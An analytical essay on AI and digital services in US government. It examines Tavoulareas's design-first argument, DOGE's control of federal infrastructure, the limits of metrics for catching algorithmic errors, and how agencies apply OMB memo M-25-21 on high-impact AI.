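Tavoulareas discusses AI briefly in the February 2025 essay, in the part on why design matters. Good designers, she writes, set aside their assumptions, listen to people and put others' needs first. She finds it ironic that companies gave up the methods behind some of the most "disruptive" digital products in favor of AI. As examples of the rapid decline that followed, she cites Google search, the spread of low-quality "slop" online and the news summaries that Apple had to withdraw. She asks whom technology serves if nobody focuses on people.

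The Apple example was largely right when she wrote it but is now out of date. In January 2025 Apple suspended AI summaries of notifications from news and entertainment apps after some summaries misstated headlines. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that a summary could change a headline's meaning.

Google, by contrast, has given AI answers a larger place in search. Whether search is worse depends on the measure, and Tavoulareas offers none. People were already complaining about spam and advertising in search results before Google added those answers. Slop is even weaker evidence, because much of it is AI-generated material that people post, which is a poor guide to how the platforms design their products.

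She also gives no evidence that these companies stopped doing user research, or that quality fell because they did. Her point about method doesn't depend on these examples, though, or on AI performing badly. A more capable model would misstate fewer headlines, but Apple would still need to find out whether readers wanted them summarized.

### A chatbot or a clearer letter

A sprint might change an agency's plans, as in this example with invented figures. A benefits agency receives 40,000 calls a month and wants a chatbot that costs $1.2 million a year. The vendor expects it to resolve 30% of the calls, or 12,000 a month.

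Before signing, the agency spends two weeks on discovery. The team listens to a random sample of 400 recorded calls, sits with the operators and watches several recipients open their mail. It finds that 60% of the callers were asking about the same renewal letter. The letter's first page warns that benefits will end on a certain date, and only the second page explains that people who have already returned their form can ignore the warning.

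With a sample of that size, the true share is probably between 55% and 65%. The letter therefore causes about 24,000 calls a month. If a clearer version cost perhaps $60,000 and prevented half of them, it would eliminate 12,000 calls a month, as many as the chatbot was supposed to handle. It could also help people who misread the letter and gave up without calling, whom the chatbot would never reach.

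An agency that counted outputs could report 12,000 successful chatbot conversations a month even if most of them were about confusion the agency had caused. A better measure would be the share of eligible households that renew on time.

The agency might still want a chatbot for the other 28,000 calls, especially if many come at night or in languages that its operators do not speak. It could also use AI during the sprint to sort a year of call transcripts by subject, while staff check a sample of the results. And if a court settlement dictates the wording of the letter, the chatbot may be the quicker fix.

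### The cost of waiting

Discovery takes time, and delay can do harm. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US government is adopting AI too slowly. It reports that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be AI-related, and that the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. These figures predate the nearly free chatbot offers of August 2025, which made access much easier, but agencies with access don't necessarily use the tools well.

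Forethought gives three reasons for agencies to adopt AI faster. They may need it to respond to dangers that AI creates, such as faster cyberattacks. Companies and other groups that use AI well could become too powerful for elected institutions to oversee. And an agency that puts off adoption may have to rush in a crisis, with little time for testing and no experienced staff. Forethought also warns that hasty adoption could lead to unsafe systems or weaken oversight, so it favors hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and modernizing old systems. Tavoulareas would probably agree with many of these recommendations.

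Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) says that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on Social Security disability benefits, and argues that AI could have shortened the wait by doing a first review of the documents. At that rate, about 2,300 people die every four weeks. If the tool worked and every other step was ready, delaying it for even a one-month sprint would do serious harm.

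The other steps are usually not ready. VA leaders told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, and an agency can run a discovery sprint while it prepares the contract. A month of discovery adds little to that time, and may save far more if it stops the agency from buying the wrong tool. In the disability case, discovery could show whether reading documents is what delays decisions, or whether most of the time is spent waiting for medical records.

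The answer is weaker if an agency requires a sprint before every small trial, because the sprint could become one more approval to obtain. The Niskanen Center's *AI in government from tools to transformation* attributes slow progress mainly to government structures and habits, including excessive risk management. If a trial is cheap and reversible, such as letting staff draft internal notes with a chatbot, running it may be the quickest way to learn what people need.

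A sprint also does little about Forethought's longer-term concern. Ten teams could each conclude, correctly, that their problem needs a better letter or a simpler rule, and the agency would still have no experience with AI when it needed some. Because a sprint starts with people who already use a service, it is also poorly suited to threats that have not yet affected anyone. Agencies would have to prepare for those separately, by training staff and testing systems before a service needs them.

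## Who controls government systems and how their use is checked

Even if a team builds the right tool for the right problem, someone else can decide what it is used for. Tavoulareas thinks this power belongs largely to whoever controls the government's technical infrastructure, which Tavoulareas wrote in February 2025 "can accelerate or obstruct policy goals." For example, an agency can't pay a new benefit until someone changes the payment software. Someone who can edit the eligibility rules in that software can also narrow the benefit without any change in the law.

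She says she and many colleagues spent about ten years trying to convince lawmakers, academics and journalists of this, mostly without success. She thinks Trump and Musk already understood it.

### DOGE's route through the government

Her main evidence is the order in which DOGE moved. She told Moynihan that it went first to USDS, then to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles the government's human resources, then to GSA, and then to the Treasury. "Even the money was the fourth stop," she said. DOGE did not start with policy offices or the secretaries' suites.

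Tavoulareas gives no dates. The executive order of January 20, 2025, confirms the first stop, since it made USDS the home of DOGE. *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, also dates the replacement of USDS to the start of the administration. The order of the other three stops is Tavoulareas's reconstruction. The actual order may have been less tidy than she suggests, since DOGE teams could work in several agencies at once.

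The sequence also has other possible explanations. DOGE started at USDS because the executive order put it there, and anyone planning to cut the workforce would naturally go to OPM early. The Treasury's payment operation is a set of computer systems, so reaching it fourth doesn't show that DOGE ranked technology above money. The agencies she cites are better evidence than their sequence, because OPM, GSA and the Treasury all run services that other agencies depend on.

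DOGE also needed the president's authority to get access to government systems. Once it had access, a small number of people could act quickly across many agencies. This suggests that control of infrastructure increases the reach of political power more than it replaces it.

The official in charge of information security for VA.gov was fired. Tavoulareas says the site has millions of users a month and holds a lot of veterans' personal information. She does not report a breach or say who took over the work. If nobody did, the firing weakened the site's security even though its code did not change.

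### How she compares USDS and DOGE

Tavoulareas concedes that USDS and DOGE start from the same premise, that the government is failing to deliver what it promises the public. She also says the government wastes billions of dollars a year on software that doesn't work or that nobody needs, but she objects to what DOGE did about these problems.

Tavoulareas sees differences between DOGE and USDS in structure, mission and personnel. DOGE has a higher standing in the White House and aims at efficiency rather than better services, and in February 2025 she could see only its cost-cutting. It has overwhelmingly sought engineers and developers. USDS wanted them too, but it also had designers and product specialists who helped decide what the engineers should work on. A team without such people may very quickly build what its leaders ask for and never learn that applicants cannot use it.

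This comparison leads to her question about whom technology serves, and Schneier and Sanders ask much the same about AI. They describe a DOGE tool meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Similar software could instead look for outdated or duplicate provisions, as people in Ireland have done without AI. The result depends on what the people in charge set the software to look for.

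### When in-house capacity changes hands

USDS is the hardest case for Tavoulareas's argument. It was the kind of in-house capacity she favors, but because Obama had launched it from the White House, a new president was able to rename it, move it and give it a new purpose with a single order, without going to Congress. Some of the things she credits for its success, such as backing from the top and staff who worked inside other agencies, would also have been useful to DOGE.

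Tavoulareas acknowledges part of this problem when she says that some people in USDS had wanted the higher standing DOGE later received. With that standing under Obama, USDS might have fixed more services, but DOGE would have inherited a stronger organization. She doesn't say whether they were wrong to want it.

Outsourcing would probably not have been safer. Contractors take instructions from the officials who manage their contracts, so an administration can redirect their work too. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were already involved in 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies described how they were developed. Employees may be better placed than outsiders to see what a system is doing and object, but an administration can fire them, as this one did.

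Spreading technical staff more widely would help somewhat. Tavoulareas counts decentralization among the principles of civic tech, and Pham told Moynihan that "we need as many different versions as possible" because some survive political change better than others. Unlike state and local teams, federal teams all answer to the president, however many there are, and the January order covered every agency.

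Schneier and Sanders want independent inspectors, with legal backing, to enforce standards for government technology, and they note that the administration had already fired inspectors general. Tavoulareas has not set out a similar plan. Her essay and interview explain why control matters, but not who should audit a system, how people should appeal its decisions, what an agency should disclose, or who is liable for harm.

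### What a dashboard can miss

An auditor or inspector also needs a way to notice that a system has gone wrong. Tavoulareas thinks policy circles rely too heavily on numbers for this and leave no room for "observable reality," which seems to mean what people can see by watching a service at work. Her example is Nokia, which she says lost the cellphone market because it valued only information it could measure. This is weak evidence, since Nokia's decline has other plausible explanations, including software inferior to its rivals'.

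In *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues more fully that people who collect data remove much of its context so that it makes sense to strangers. A letter grade is easier to average and send to another university than a teacher's written comments. Categories also hide details. The international system for classifying diseases has separate entries for falls from a bed, a chair and a commode, but groups falls from trees and haystacks under "other." Nguyen accepts that data is useful on a large scale because of this simplification.

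In a hypothetical example, a federal agency uses an AI tool to decide which of 10,000 monthly applicants qualify for a benefit, and its dashboard reports 95% accuracy. The tool treats one month's pay as typical, which it often isn't for seasonal workers.

| Applicants (illustrative) | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,200 | 100 | 98.9% |
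| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

Staff in a farming area could notice the problem within weeks, because many seasonal workers would return with pay stubs to dispute the result. The dashboard would keep showing 95% until someone counted seasonal workers separately. But once a caseworker points out the group, an analyst can check whether the same thing is happening nationwide.

Observation works much less well for errors that are rare or widely spread. Suppose the tool also ignores a document in one of every 500 applications, at random. If 100 caseworkers each handle 100 applications a month, that makes 20 errors a month, but a typical caseworker will see one only about every five months and will probably treat it as a fluke. Someone would have to compare records from many offices to find the pattern.

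Measurement has also revealed failures. Samantha Shorey's *AI and Government Workers* (2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, describes a gunshot detector in San José, California, that was right only about half the time. The public could learn this because the city requires technology vendors to supply performance figures.

Shorey also gives a reason why staff may miss concentrated errors. She cites research showing that people tend to defer to an algorithm's recommendation even when other information contradicts it, especially if the recommendation fits a stereotype. If a chatbot has replaced the interview, a caseworker may never hear an applicant explain that the harvest lasts only two months.

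Tavoulareas calls measurable information "only a fraction of the picture," which implies that it is still useful. Applied to AI, her argument is best read as a case for keeping staff in contact with applicants and using what staff see to help decide what the agency measures.

### The federal rules on using AI

The main rule on how federal agencies use AI is memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), issued it on April 3, 2025, to replace a Biden-era memo. M-25-21 appears to remain in force. OPM advised agencies on how to apply it in August 2026, and a month later an inspector general used OMB's AI requirements to assess the Small Business Administration (SBA).

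The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used as a principal basis for deciding benefit applications or detecting fraud against government services. Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not help develop it must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must offer people a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public.

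An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the tool, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing because following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. The memo does not cover national security systems.

These rules cover some of what Tavoulareas leaves out. They suggest watching people use a system as one way to get feedback, which is close to her method. But according to a footnote, the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public." An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects would therefore have to rely on appeal rights in other laws. GSA's new purchasing terms would not help much, because they mostly concern vendors' obligations to the government.

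An agency could still overlook the seasonal workers in the example. The memo tells agencies to guard against unlawful discrimination and, where relevant, to describe what their data contains about legally protected groups. Seasonal workers are not generally such a group, so an agency could meet both requirements without checking how the tool treats them. Appeals might reveal the problem, but only if enough applicants appealed and someone looked for a pattern.

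### How agencies apply the rules

Whether an AI tool must be tested and monitored depends largely on whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Under Vought's memo, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. OPM interprets the phrase narrowly in its August guidance on federal hiring. It says AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. Tools that help evaluate job applicants would therefore usually not have to meet these requirements.

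Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job. OPM's interpretation is reasonable if officials review the evidence independently. The research on deference suggests they often may not, and an agency that has skipped the monitoring will have trouble finding out whether they do.

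Agencies already disagree about which tools count as high-impact. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement classified tools as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, classified tools as high-impact even when it noted that their output was not the sole basis for action.

Brookings studied the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than the year before, and classified 445 as high-impact. For more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses, the lists omitted some of the required information about managing risk. Agencies may have tested some of these tools without reporting it, and they had until April 2026 to document the required practices. Even so, the public could not tell from the lists whether the safeguards existed.

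Brookings also matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of the uses that agencies had previously flagged as affecting rights or safety, they placed 85% in the new high-impact category. They downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, they said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The lists leave out AI deployed by DOGE, the organization whose control of government systems most worries Tavoulareas.

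The SBA shows why outside inspection matters. Its inspector general found that the agency's list omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent, but the inspector general disagreed. The SBA had not convened its AI governance board or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

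The federal memo does not govern state programs, where some of the clearest failures have occurred. Shorey's report for the Roosevelt Institute draws on news stories, research and private discussions, so it shows how such failures happen but not how common they are. In Idaho and Arkansas, algorithms sharply cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

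Arkansas used an algorithm from an outside nonprofit, and the people who lost care sued the state, not the nonprofit. Idaho had developed its software in-house but at first refused to explain how it worked, calling it a "trade secret." Courts eventually ruled both programs illegal, but the plaintiffs still had little idea how the systems had reduced their care.
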